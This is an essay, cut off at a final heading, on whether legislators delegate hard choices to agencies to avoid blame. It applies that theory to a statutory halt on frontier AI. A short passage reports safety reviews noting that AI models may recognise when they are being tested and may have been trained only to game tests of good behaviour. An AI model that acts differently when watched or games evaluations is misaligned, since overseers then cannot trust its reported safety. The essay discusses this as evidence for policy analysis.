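# Do legislatures delegate hard choices to avoid blame? The theory, and what it predicts about halting AI

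## Two ways a legislature could halt AI development

A legislature delegates when it gives an agency the power to make binding decisions that the legislature could have made itself. An agency here is a public body, run by appointed officials, that writes and enforces rules under a statute. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, decides which new medicines companies may sell in the United States. Congress could in principle vote on each medicine, but it chose long ago to leave those decisions to officials.

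Political scientists disagree about why legislators delegate decisions. Some think they do it largely so that voters will blame the officials who make the decisions that hurt somebody. Others point to other motives, such as a lack of expertise, a lack of time, or a wish to protect a policy from the next majority.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by September 2026 a number of researchers and industry leaders had come to think the danger of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing its development. A government that agreed with them could pass a law ordering developers to stop. It could also pass a law ordering them to be safe and leave an agency to decide what "safe" means. Development would stop under this second law because nobody can yet show that AI is safe. If legislators delegate to avoid blame, the second law should be easier to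 pass.

### From statute to rule

A statute is a law that the legislature itself passes. Many statutes set a goal and leave an agency to fill in the details through a rule, also called a regulation. Such rules can carry the full force of law, according to *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. The guide quotes a federal appeals court, which wrote in 1987 that an agency writing a rule of this kind "stands in the place of Congress and makes law."

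Under the default procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must first publish a proposed rule and invite comments from anyone interested, typically for at least 30 days. It then publishes the final rule with an explanation and its answers to the comments, and in most cases at least another 30 days must pass before the rule takes effect. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs usually sees important rules before the public does. It checks them against the president's preferences and, where the economic stakes are large, reviews the agency's analysis of whether the benefits justify the costs. A rule that stopped the leading AI companies from building new models would plainly qualify for both reviews. A president who disliked it could press for a weaker version at this stage, and no member of Congress would have to vote.

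Once the rule is in force, firms comply with it or stop the activity it covers. A firm that thinks the rule is unlawful can sue. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a court may throw out a rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers under the statute, violates a constitutional right or was made without a required procedure. A court may also order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably.

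The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and from this the courts have developed the "nondelegation doctrine", a loose limit on how much of that power Congress can give to others, such as an agency. The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a statute that told the telecommunications regulator to collect "sufficient" money from phone carriers to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and hospitals. The statute set no cap, and for the first quarter of 2022 the regulator had set the charge at 25.2% of carriers' projected revenue. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because Congress had made clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), notes that the Court has struck down statutes on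 this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

A statute that told an agency to keep advanced AI under human control, and gave it reasonably definite limits, would therefore probably survive a nondelegation challenge. A separate doctrine is a greater obstacle. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance, and halting frontier AI is a clear example. So Congress could not pass a vague mandate to "promote AI safety" and rely on the agency to interpret it as a power to stop the industry. The statute would have to state the power to refuse permission explicitly, and opponents could read it before the vote.

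### One clause for each route

The following two clauses are hypothetical and simplified to show the difference. In both, a "frontier AI model" is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Both laws would use the same technical definition, whichever one Congress chose.

The first clause would read:

> No person shall train a frontier AI model during the five years after this Act takes effect.

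This is an open pause: a statute that says in plain words that a class of AI development must stop. The other clause would read:

> No person shall train a frontier AI model until the Agency has certified, under standards that it shall set by rule, that the developer has shown the model to be safe.

An affirmative safety requirement forbids an activity until the developer has shown it to be safe. Medicine regulation works this way. A company can sell most other products, such as chairs, without prior approval, and a regulator or an injured customer must show that a product is dangerous. If no AI developer can yet meet the requirement, the result is a de facto halt, even though no law explicitly orders one.

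The open pause would end after five years, or earlier if Congress votes to end it. The safety requirement has no end date. It would halt development until a developer meets the standard, which might happen next year or never, or until the agency adopts an easier standard.

Small changes in drafting also matter. In the sample clause, the statute itself imposes the prohibition, so developers would have to stop on the first day and could not resume until the agency had written its standard and somebody had met it. Any delay by the agency would lengthen the halt. If the clause instead read, "The Agency shall set safety standards by rule, and no person shall train a frontier AI model in breach of them," nothing would stop until the final rule took effect, and delay would favour the developers. A newspaper could accurately describe either version as a law requiring AI to be safe.

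### Why a safety requirement could stop frontier AI now

Whether the second clause halted anything would depend on how much evidence of safety the agency demanded and how much developers could produce. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a detailed attempt at such evidence in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report includes an argument about misalignment, which roughly means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal, and that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. It also listed ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise when they are being tested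 more often than it believes.

In the document, published on 14 August 2026 and covering the period up to 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, published its assessment of the misalignment argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Their best guess was still that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities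 were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well.

These two views are consistent, just as a doctor can think a lump is probably harmless and still decline to rule out cancer without a biopsy. But a law has to be based on one standard or the other, and the word "safe" in the sample clause doesn't specify which. If the agency asked for a best estimate that catastrophe was unlikely, Anthropic's July models would pass on METR's view of them. If it asked the developer to rule out dangerous misalignment with confidence, the same models would fail, and "far from adequate" suggests that they would fail by a wide margin. Whether the law created a licensing scheme or a de facto halt could thus depend on one phrase about the burden of proof, in a rule that officials would write after Congress had voted.

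The reassuring half of METR's judgement will also go out of date quickly. If a model is safe because it cannot do very much, a regulator can infer little from that about the next model, which its makers will have built to do more. The sample clause would apply to those next models.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions. METR's other reviews do point the same way, though. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D, in which AI systems take over AI research, was very low. METR had much wider access to internal data for the August edition. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's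 Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

All of this concerns one company, but Cotra, who works at METR and was writing in a personal capacity, argued that no developer could do much better. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to game the tests. According to Cotra, no company's public safety claims cover all the important questions. Outsiders do not know what the companies now do to manage the risk or how well it works, so even the prerequisites for discussing safety standards are missing.

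Cotra's essay urges companies and outside investigators to publish far more evidence, so that the industry can eventually have shared, uniformly enforced technical standards. If Cotra is right, a legislature could stop everyone at once by demanding proof before the science exists, though the essay does not propose this.

The same gap would cause trouble for the agency, and I doubt that advocates of this route can assume otherwise. Officials with no accepted way of measuring the risk would struggle to explain to a court why they drew the line where they did, and a court may strike down an arbitrary rule. They might find it safer to accept whatever evidence the best developer could supply. Developers would then be able to meet the requirement by filing paperwork, even if it had looked impossible to meet when the legislature voted for it.

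Developers are unlikely to impose the stricter test on themselves. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relayed a critic's complaint that Anthropic had rewritten its safety policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### What a legislator stands to gain or lose

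Either halt would impose costs that people could feel, such as lost jobs and investment, falling share prices, and delayed products. The benefit would be avoiding a catastrophe, which is hard to show voters. Political scientists use the term "credit claiming" for action meant to make voters thank officeholders for a benefit, as when a member of Congress attends the opening of a bridge. "Blame avoidance" is action meant to reduce the blame officeholders will bear for a loss. A halt to AI would give legislators little opportunity to claim credit and plenty of reason to avoid blame.

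Blame avoidance is troubling because it weakens accountability, which is voters' ability to learn who made a decision, judge it, and reward or punish that person. According to the Congressional Research Service, a common complaint about delegation is that the officials who write rules are less directly accountable to the electorate than members of Congress are. Voters cannot remove an agency's staff from office. An earlier Congressional Research Service guide, *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2013), ranked regulation with taxing and spending as a basic tool of government, but also noted that people examine it less often than policymaking by Congress or the president.

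The common question of which route is more "politically feasible" combines three questions that can have different answers.

A measure is enactable if it can pass a legislature, whether or not it would then stop AI development. The open pause would stop development by its own terms, provided that someone enforces it and its definition covers the right models. The safety requirement would do so only if the agency sets a demanding standard, the White House lets it through and the courts uphold it. The safety requirement might well be the more enactable of the two because some of the people voting for it expect that it will never stop anyone.

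The two approaches also differ in how a halt could be undone once its drawbacks are felt. To lift an open pause early, Congress would ordinarily have to pass another law, with another recorded vote. An agency can loosen its own standard through notice and comment, without a vote in Congress. Congress can also overturn an agency's rule through the fast-track procedure in the Congressional Review Act, or forbid the agency to spend money on enforcement. The fast track would work poorly against the sample clause, since it would remove the standard but leave in place the statutory ban on training without a certificate. Under the alternative wording, where the prohibition depends on the rule, overturning the rule would end the halt.

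The two clauses might stop work at the same laboratories at the same time, but they carry different political risks for the legislators who vote for them. A legislator who supports the open pause has voted to stop AI development, and an opponent can quote that in an advertisement. Supporters of the safety requirement have voted for AI to be safe, and can say they did not expect the agency to reject the first application. It is unclear whether that difference is enough to pass a bill, since the companies it would stop can understand the effect of either clause.

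## The view that legislators delegate to shift blame

Scholars who think legislators delegate to shift blame are thinking mainly of voters, most of whom never read a statute, unlike the companies a law would stop. They argue that people who lose a job or pay more for petrol get angry with whoever gave the order, so legislators would rather have an official give it.

According to Postell (2023), much of the research on Congress offers two reasons for delegation: Congress lacks the expertise to solve complex problems, and its members want credit for vague goals while unelected officials take responsibility for the resulting burdens. Postell thinks this account is incomplete.

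### Why politicians fear blame

Well into the 1980s, most students of Congress thought members won re-election mainly by claiming credit, according to Twight's *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* (1991). David Mayhew had argued in 1974 that legislators who could not plausibly claim credit for a benefit could still gain votes by "position-taking", or publicly holding the popular view. Weaver then argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones.

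Weaver's explanation was voters' negativity bias, their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Suppose a law gives $200 each to 1,000 voters and takes $200 each from another 1,000. If one in ten of the losers changes their vote because of the law, but only one in twenty of the winners does, the law's supporters end up 50 votes worse off.

*Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) draws on psychological findings that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain and pay more attention to negative information than to positive. Campaign money is therefore usually better spent attacking an opponent than praising oneself, and a legislator who votes for something painful gives an opponent material for such attacks.

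Besides re-election, some politicians want cleaner air or a place in the history books. Weaver argued in 1986 that they have to keep their jobs first: "Those who fail to avoid blame are likely to find themselves unemployed." On this view, a legislator can care sincerely about a policy and still refuse to be seen voting for it.

In Twight's summary of Weaver's argument, whether fear of blame decides a legislator's vote depends on how the legislator expects the costs and benefits to fall on constituents. If nearly all of them gain, the legislator will happily claim credit. If one group stands to lose a lot and another stands to gain a lot, the legislator will mainly try to avoid blame, because the losers will remember.

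### Passing the buck and its rivals

Weaver listed several ways for politicians to avoid blame. They can delegate the decision to somebody else, which he called "passing the buck". They can look for a scapegoat, or desert an unpopular side before the vote, which he called "jumping on the bandwagon". Leaders of all parties can also "circle the wagons" by taking the painful decision together, so that nobody can exploit it.

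American military base closures show how this can work. A closure eliminates many jobs in one district and saves every other district a little money. Members of Congress fight hard to keep the bases in their districts, so Congress handed the choice to temporary commissions. Each commission drew up a list that Congress could accept or reject only as a whole. In several rounds, the list took effect automatically unless Congress voted it down. No member had to vote to close a particular base, and those who lost one could denounce the commission while the closures went ahead.

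Weaver's 2013 paper also counts the commission on Social Security, the public pension system, as a success. Its recommendations were the basis of a 1983 law that stabilised the system's finances for decades. But the commission nearly failed, and an unusually urgent deadline helped it succeed. Without a deal, the system would within months have been unable to pay full benefits.

Weaver judged that commissions have failed far more often than they have succeeded. The Bowles-Simpson commission on the federal deficit did not get enough support from its own members to formally submit its proposals to Congress. The main obstacle is disagreement about goals. Legislators who care deeply about tax or pensions will not give an outside body the power to impose a result they might hate. Weaver concluded that passing the buck works best where the parties are not far apart on substance but "need a collective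 fig leaf" against voters' anger. It can help a majority that privately wants an unpopular policy, but it does much less for a legislature that is split over whether it wants the policy.

A legislator who fears blame can also keep the question from coming up, which is simpler than delegating. Weaver called this agenda limitation. A committee chair who lets a bill die spares every colleague a recorded vote, whereas delegating still requires legislators to vote for the statute that creates the power. So a legislator who wants only to avoid blame has no reason to support a safety requirement for AI, and some reason to keep it off the agenda. Delegation becomes attractive when the legislator also wants credit, or when doing nothing would itself anger voters.

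The political scientist Christopher Hood later sorted these tactics into three types in *The Blame Game* (2011). Presentational strategies are attempts to change what people think happened. Policy strategies involve choosing rules and routines that leave the officeholder with little to answer for. Agency strategies involve arranging who will be responsible if something goes wrong. ("Agency" here refers to who acts, and the responsible body need not be a government agency.) James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, gave the example of a government that contracts out a public service so that the contractor may take the blame when the service fails.

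Automatic triggers are an alternative to delegation. A legislature can pass a formula today that cuts pensions in ten years if people live longer. The cuts come long after the vote, so legislators are less likely to be blamed for them. Weaver described politicians who use this method as wanting "clean hands". Several European countries passed such formulas, but Swedish and German politicians softened the automatic cuts as elections approached, which suggests that voters still knew whom to blame.

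### Tracing a cost back to a vote

R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) explains a legislator's risk of blame in terms of traceability, which is how easily a voter can connect a felt cost to that legislator's vote. To trace a cost, the voter must notice it, be able to link it to something the government did, and be able to see what their own representative contributed. If any of these conditions is missing, the representative is fairly safe.

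A petrol tax increase meets all three conditions. The price rises on a known day, newspapers report the law that raised it, and the roll call lists every member who voted yes. Suppose instead that Congress orders an agency to protect public health, and four years later the agency requires refiners to change how they make petrol. The price still rises. A curious driver can find the agency's rule, but it rests on an earlier statute with an appealing title. The local member may have voted for that statute along with almost everyone else, or may not have been in Congress at the time.

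The time lag matters as much as the agency does. Arnold paid particular attention to policies whose benefits come early and whose costs come late or are spread thinly over many people. When an agency has to propose a rule, take comments and defend the result in court, the costs come later without anyone planning the delay.

A challenger can repair the broken chain, at some expense, by buying advertisements that connect the old vote to the new price.

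### Fiorina's model

Weaver and Arnold explain why a legislator might want to avoid blame by delegating to an agency. But a legislator who gives up responsibility for the pain a policy causes may also give up responsibility for its benefits. Morris Fiorina, then at the California Institute of Technology, had already built a theory around this trade-off.

Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, asked why Congress regulates industries through agencies when it could write specific prohibitions and let the courts enforce them. Many politicians of the late nineteenth century saw no reason to go beyond such prohibitions. Fiorina found four kinds of explanation in the literature: legislators thought agencies were better at the job, held an ideology that favoured administrators, were unsure how regulation would turn out, or wanted to escape the political and other costs of regulating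 directly. Fiorina reached no firm conclusions, but suspected that common appeals to the complexity of modern problems and the shortage of legislators' time were "largely rationalizations", since politicians with an incentive to master a subject usually manage it.

In the responsibility-shifting version of the theory, a legislator knows exactly what benefits and costs a regulation will bring. If the legislator votes for a specific law that courts will enforce, the people who gain give the legislator full credit and the people who lose give full blame. If an agency enforces the law instead, some of the credit and blame shift to the agency. The legislator will prefer the agency if this shift reduces blame by a larger proportion than credit, and the courts if it reduces credit by a larger proportion.

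In this basic form, the agency only enforces a rule that Congress has written. Political scientists usually use "delegation" more broadly, to include the power to decide what the rule will be. A follow-up working paper, *Group Concentration and the Delegation of Legislative Authority* (1982), asked why legislators would give unelected officials "even the formulation of public policy", and again looked for political incentives before managerial ones.

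The theory implies that most members of Congress should want to write a regulation into law themselves, and take credit for it, if it benefits most districts, but should prefer to leave it to an agency if it harms most districts. Fiorina wrote that broad enthusiasm in Congress for a new agency "might make us suspicious about the scope of the anticipated benefits".

How well delegation shifts blame also depends on how organised the affected groups are. A well-organised industry employs people to follow Congress and will know which members helped or hurt it, whether or not the law delegates the decision, but unorganised voters will not. Delegation should therefore suit a policy that benefits an organised group at the public's expense, because the group thanks the legislator and the public, if it notices, blames the agency. When the benefits are spread widely and the losses fall on a few organised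 firms, delegation protects the legislator less, because the firms know whom to punish. Fiorina expected more precise statutes in those cases.

Fiorina had pointed out another attraction of delegation in an earlier book, *Congress: Keystone of the Washington Establishment* (1977). When an agency makes life difficult for people, a legislator can help them deal with it. A constituent who gets a permit after a call from the legislator's office is likely to be grateful, even if the legislator voted for the law that required the permit.

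### The trade-off in numbers

The following simplified version of the argument is an illustration, not Fiorina's own algebra. Suppose a policy would bring a legislator credit *b* and blame *c* if Congress enacted it openly. The value of *c* already includes negativity bias. For example, if voters punish a loss one and a half times as heavily as they reward an equal gain, a loss of 8 produces blame of 12.

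If Congress delegates instead, the legislator keeps a share α of the credit and a share β of the blame. Both shares lie between 0 and 1. The three options then have these payoffs:

- doing nothing: 0
- acting openly: *b* − *c*
- delegating: α*b* − β*c*

Acting openly is a losing move when *c* is greater than *b*. Delegating still pays when α*b* − β*c* is greater than 0, which means that *c* must be less than (α/β)*b*. So delegation makes an otherwise losing policy worth passing only when

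*b* < *c* < (α/β)*b*.

There is room between those limits only if α is larger than β, meaning that delegation reduces blame more than it reduces credit. If delegation cut both in half, a policy with credit of 10 and blame of 12 would go from a payoff of −2 to −1, and the legislator would still do nothing.

Now let *b* = 10, α = 0.7 and β = 0.4 (invented numbers), so that a legislator who delegates gives up 30% of the credit and avoids 60% of the blame.

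| Blame if open (*c*) | Payoff from acting openly | Payoff from delegating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5.4 | Act openly |
| 6 | 4 | 4.6 | Delegate |
| 12 | −2 | 2.2 | Delegate |
| 18 | −8 | −0.2 | Do nothing |

When the blame is 4, the legislator would rather take all the credit and all the blame, as with a popular law. When it is 6, both options leave the legislator better off, but delegating is slightly better. (The switch comes at *c* = 5, where both payoffs equal 5.) Delegation changes what the legislature does only in the row where the blame is 12, since the law would fail in an open vote but pass if the choice were delegated. When the blame is above 17.5, as in the row where it is 18, the agency cannot absorb enough of it to make delegating worthwhile.

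A legislature may delegate a decision that it could have made openly. This happens in the row with blame of 6, where the members delegate because they prefer slightly less blame. Anyone who claims that delegation makes an unpopular policy possible has to show that the policy falls in the middle band. The width of that band depends on α and β, which no one can infer from a statute.

Mayhew's position-taking offers one reason why blame should shrink more than credit. A legislator can get credit for supporting clean air or safe AI on the day of the vote, before the policy has achieved anything. Most of the blame comes only when somebody feels the burden of the policy, and by then an agency has issued the order in its own name. The share α could still be low, because the head of the agency may get the credit if the policy works well.

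The illustration also assumes that doing nothing brings no blame, which is often wrong after a disaster or during a public scare. Suppose instead that doing nothing brings blame of 2. In the bottom row, delegating, at −0.2, is then better than doing nothing, at −2, so the legislature passes a law that its members expect to leave them slightly worse off than if the issue had never come up. Acting openly, at −8, is still the worst option. Public alarm can thus lead a legislature to delegate a policy that it would never pass openly.

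Voters might still blame legislators for what an agency does. Legislators who set up an agency are responsible for its actions, and a challenger has every reason to point this out. The defence of the theory is that making this connection takes effort. If a rule costs each household a few dollars a year, hardly anyone will trace those dollars to a vote in the legislature, and a challenger who spends money explaining the link will change few people's votes. That defence weakens as the cost to each voter grows. It also doesn't establish whether voters forgive legislators who delegate, which researchers have had to test by experiment.

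### Voting for the same words and expecting different things

Uncertainty gives legislators another political reason to be vague. Suppose members disagree about how much of a pollutant to allow, from none up to 20 parts per billion. Writing 10 into the law would certainly disappoint both camps, but if Congress tells an agency to set a "reasonable" limit, the environmentalists can hope for 2 and the manufacturers for 18. Fiorina used an earlier result by the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle to show that the vague law beats the precise one in a majority vote when most legislators would rather gamble than accept the average outcome for certain.

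Something like this happened in 1887, when Congress debated the Interstate Commerce Act, which created a federal commission to regulate the railways. Representative Dibble complained that one member would vote for a phrase because it meant one thing, and another because it meant "exactly the reverse". The bill passed, and neither railway executives nor their opponents were sure whether the commission would be friendly or hostile to the railways.

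This argument is in tension with Weaver's, because the gamble appeals only to people who like risk, and Weaver counted dislike of risk among the causes of blame avoidance. The two can be reconciled if legislators are willing to risk the policy because their seats are not at risk. On this reading, if the agency picks a limit that half the country hates, those people complain to the agency instead of their legislators. Vagueness lets members with opposite aims vote the same way, and shifting the blame makes it safe for them to do so.

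### Clean air and leaded petrol

David Schoenbrod, a law professor at New York Law School, has made the Clean Air Act of 1970 a leading example of blame shifting. The Act is a good test because it promised something almost everyone wanted, but keeping that promise required imposing burdens that many people would hate.

The Act, which passed almost unanimously, ordered the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue regulations that would protect health from every harmful pollutant, everywhere in the country, by fixed deadlines. Citizens could sue if the agency failed in its duties. *Cleaning Out the Statutory Junk* (Schoenbrod 2018) recounts that the bill's chief sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, announced that all Americans "shall have clean air to breathe within the 1970s".

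Legislators left the specifics to the EPA. Meeting the deadlines would have required drastic steps, such as removing most cars from the roads of Southern California. The agency missed deadlines and also imposed burdens, and according to Schoenbrod, legislators blamed it for both.

Congress had found a way to keep α high and β low. Vague delegation normally reduces the credit a legislator gets, because there is nothing definite to boast of. But the 1970 Act was vague only about who would have to give up what. It specified the result and the date, so members could tell voters they had voted for healthy air.

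Lead shows the arrangement at its worst. Refiners added lead to petrol, cars released it into the air, and it damaged children's brains. Schoenbrod spent part of the 1970s suing the EPA on behalf of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to make the agency protect children from this lead. A federal appeals court agreed in 1976 that the agency was failing in its duty, but winning in court sped up the EPA's work only a little. The agency did little about the health threat during that decade, under presidents of both parties. Most of the cuts it did achieve were meant to protect the emission controls on new cars, which needed unleaded petrol from the 1975 model year because lead ruined those controls. About 100 million older cars were still on the road.

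In *Richard Stewart's Perennial Question*, Schoenbrod reported that some legislators, including progressive Democrats, had quietly pressed the EPA to go slowly on lead. This is stronger evidence of blame shifting than the public complaints. A member who votes to protect every child's health and then privately asks the agency to delay gets credit for the promise while helping to ensure that nobody bears the burden of keeping it.

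Schoenbrod argues that Congress would have cut the lead in petrol sooner if it had been forced to write the rule itself. It would not have banned lead entirely, because members would have had to answer for the cost. But lead was the air pollution issue most on the public's mind, and an executive at the Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, admitted that "Get the lead out" had become a household slogan. Schoenbrod cautiously guesses that Congress would have ordered a 50% cut by 1975.

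Schoenbrod used that guess to estimate the harm. The EPA had calculated that the lead reductions achieved in 1980 alone prevented 6,960 deaths. Schoenbrod estimated that a 50% cut by 1975 would have removed about seven times as much additional lead over the years to 1985, and so would have prevented 48,720 deaths. This figure depends on a law that Congress never considered. If Congress had instead ordered a 20% cut, or spent five more years arguing, most of those deaths would have happened anyway.

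Schoenbrod's main support for the guess is that Congress itself set a precise and expensive rule in the same Act, requiring car manufacturers to cut other pollutants from new cars by 90% from 1970 levels by 1975. That helps his argument about lead, but it fits poorly with the broader claim that legislators avoid hard choices, because Congress made this one in public and against one of the biggest industries in the country.

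A defender of the theory can reply that this is what Fiorina expected. The costs fell first on a handful of manufacturers, who would have known whom to blame under any form of law, while the benefits went to the general public. The deadline was also five years off. But the makers of petrol and its additives were organised too, and Congress left lead to the EPA. Perhaps members feared angering the owners of those 100 million older cars. That explanation is reasonable, but one can give it only after seeing which part of the law was precise and which was not, so the theory did not predict either outcome.

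The record also doesn't show what members intended in 1970. A legislator who sincerely believed that the EPA would deliver healthy air by the deadline would also have criticised it when it failed. Schoenbrod himself gives other reasons for the form of the law. Voters had lost faith in older statutes that gave experts a broad mandate and trusted them to use it well. The courts' protection of civil rights in the 1960s suggested that judges could enforce promises of this kind. And a government that had just landed people on the Moon could plausibly promise clean air. He also admits that for years he could not see how Congress could write limits for factories and power stations, because the cost of cutting pollution varied enormously among them. It looked like "an impossibly complex job for a legislature". Fiorina dismissed this sort of explanation as a rationalisation.

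Better evidence of motive came later. In 2007 Schoenbrod and several colleagues began a project to modernise the old environmental statutes. When he and Richard Stewart, another law professor, took the proposals to Capitol Hill, people from both parties praised them and said they wished Congress had already passed them. But they doubted it would, because new statutes would make members decide how clean the air should be, while the existing ones let them keep blaming agencies and the states. This is an advocate's account of private conversations, though the people in them were describing their own workplace.

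Congress has also turned down a chance to take responsibility for agencies' rules. In 1995 some members asked Schoenbrod to help design a bill under which no regulation could take effect until Congress had voted for it. Once the bill gained support, he says, their colleagues began to worry that they would have to make the hard choices. Congress instead passed the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which allows but does not require a vote on each rule. Over the next 20 years Congress used the Act to strike down one regulation. Part of the reason is that presidents usually veto attempts to strike down rules written by their own appointees, which has nothing to do with blame. But it is harder to explain by vetoes why Congress chose an optional vote over a compulsory one.

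Lead came out of petrol much faster in the 1980s, when the EPA became more aggressive. By then the major oil companies had decided that they would make more money by no longer selling leaded petrol, which Schoenbrod thinks made strong action less dangerous politically. If he is right, delegation had not deflected enough blame to get the lead removed in the 1970s. It had got the statute through Congress, but the agency then faced the pressure that would have weakened a bill that made the hard choice openly.

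Congress did once set a major pollution limit of this kind itself, in the acid rain programme of 1990, which capped emissions by statute and let companies trade permits under the cap. Schoenbrod argues that it did so because no air pollution bill could have passed that year without a fully worked-out programme, and members would have been blamed for passing nothing. Public pressure for action can therefore lead legislators to decide openly as well as to delegate. Which they do seems to depend on whether the people whose votes are needed to pass the bill will accept a promise instead of a worked-out programme.

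### Asbestos and the timing of blame

Twight's study of American asbestos policy from the 1920s to the 1980s deals with a harm that, unlike air pollution, most people did not know about. Asbestos causes diseases that take many years to appear. The dangers had been known since at least the mid-1930s, yet the federal government mainly promoted the industry until well into the 1970s.

Twight describes four stances that legislators can take. While the losers are ignorant or too scattered to organise, politicians openly claim credit for helping the industry. As evidence of harm reaches specialists, politicians keep helping but seek credit more quietly, from the people who benefit. They turn to early-stage blame avoidance when they can no longer keep the general public uninformed, and the final stance is full-scale blame avoidance.

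Twight argues that politicians can reduce the blame they face by making it harder for voters to find out what a policy does to them, whereas most accounts of blame avoidance treat the amount of blame as fixed. Politicians may give a statute a soothing name, misstate its likely effects, or spread the harm so thinly that nobody has much reason to complain. In the model above, this reduces *c* itself. A legislator who can do this may not need to delegate to an agency to avoid blame, at least until the press reports the policy's effects.

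Twight found the asbestos history consistent with this theory. But the history would look roughly the same if legislators had been slow and badly informed, and had started to regulate once the evidence became too strong to ignore. The two explanations differ on what legislators knew while they were still promoting the industry, and whether they helped keep it from the public.

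## The view that legislators delegate for expertise, time and lasting policy

*Democratic Rulemaking* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz 2015) reports that American federal agencies issued more than 2,800 final rules in 2013, while Congress passed 72 laws. Many of the rules were minor, but Congress could not have written them all even if its members had been willing to take the blame. Many political scientists therefore assume instead that legislators care what a policy does and delegate when an agency can make better policy, make it faster or make it last longer.

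### Make or buy

The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran gave this view its best-known form. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999), they compared Congress to a company that can either make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Congress can write the details of a policy in its committees or leave them to an agency. Both options have drawbacks, and legislators delegate up to the point where those drawbacks balance.

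Writing a detailed law takes time that members could spend on something that wins more votes. Members also tend to sit on the committees that matter most to their own districts, and they trade favours ("logrolling"), so detailed bills fill up with benefits for particular places and industries. In the notorious Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, Congress itself set the import duties, and the affected industries largely supplied the numbers. Members also have less reason to master a subject when the full chamber can rewrite their committee's proposals, whereas an agency's rule becomes law without a vote.

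An agency may want a different policy from the one legislators intended when they delegated. Suppose the House wants a pollution limit of 2 parts per billion, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and they agree on 5 but let an agency set the actual limit. If the agency picks 8, both chambers would like to lower it, but the president will veto their bill. Political scientists call this "bureaucratic drift". Congress can guard against it by writing limits into the statute, as when it told officials to support farm prices at between 60% and 90% of a set benchmark. It can also require hearings, reports and appeals, so that groups with a grievance will complain to their representatives, who then don't have to watch the agency themselves.

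If that threat works well, Congress will rarely need to punish an agency. An outsider who sees Congress leaving agencies alone therefore can't tell whether its members have lost interest or control the agencies perfectly.

Epstein and O'Halloran illustrated the choice with airline safety and tax. Airline safety needs technical knowledge, Congress and the president both want fewer crashes, and everyone can see when the system fails, so members give up little by delegating. Tax is also complicated, but members gain a lot by writing it themselves, because they can give a particular industry a tax break and spread the cost over everyone else. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 had 136 major provisions, of which three delegated real authority.

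### Uncertainty and agreement

Two predictions of this theory follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose Congress wants a policy to produce an outcome of 0, and its loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 0. It can write a fixed rule that produces 0 today. If conditions later push the outcome up or down by γ, and Congress is too slow or too divided to amend the law, its loss is γ².

An agency could notice the change and correct for it, but the agency aims at its own target, which lies a distance *d* from what Congress wants. Congress's loss under delegation is therefore *d*². Delegation is better whenever

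*d* < γ.

If conditions shift by 3 and the agency's target is 2 away, Congress's loss is 9 under the fixed rule and 4 under delegation. If the agency's target is 4 away, the loss under delegation is 16, and Congress should write the rule itself. But if conditions shift by 5, the loss under the fixed rule is 25, and Congress should delegate even to that agency. So legislators with no fear of voters should still delegate more when they are less certain how a policy will turn out and when the executive agrees with them.

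*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) gives a fuller version. In its model, changing a statute takes a supermajority, so legislators on the left and the right can each block the other. Neither side will accept a new fixed policy that moves away from what it wants. But both sides lose when the world changes and the old policy starts to produce wild results, so they may agree to let an agency whose position lies between theirs adjust it, even when they cannot agree on a new policy themselves.

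In Fiorina's explanation of vague laws, opponents also vote for the same words, but they do so because they are willing to gamble on what the agency will decide. In Callander and Krehbiel's model, legislators know the agency's aims and delegate because they dislike risk. Whoever controls the agenda in the model can also limit the agency's discretion to extract something from the other side, and the policy then adapts less well than it could.

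### Tying the next government's hands

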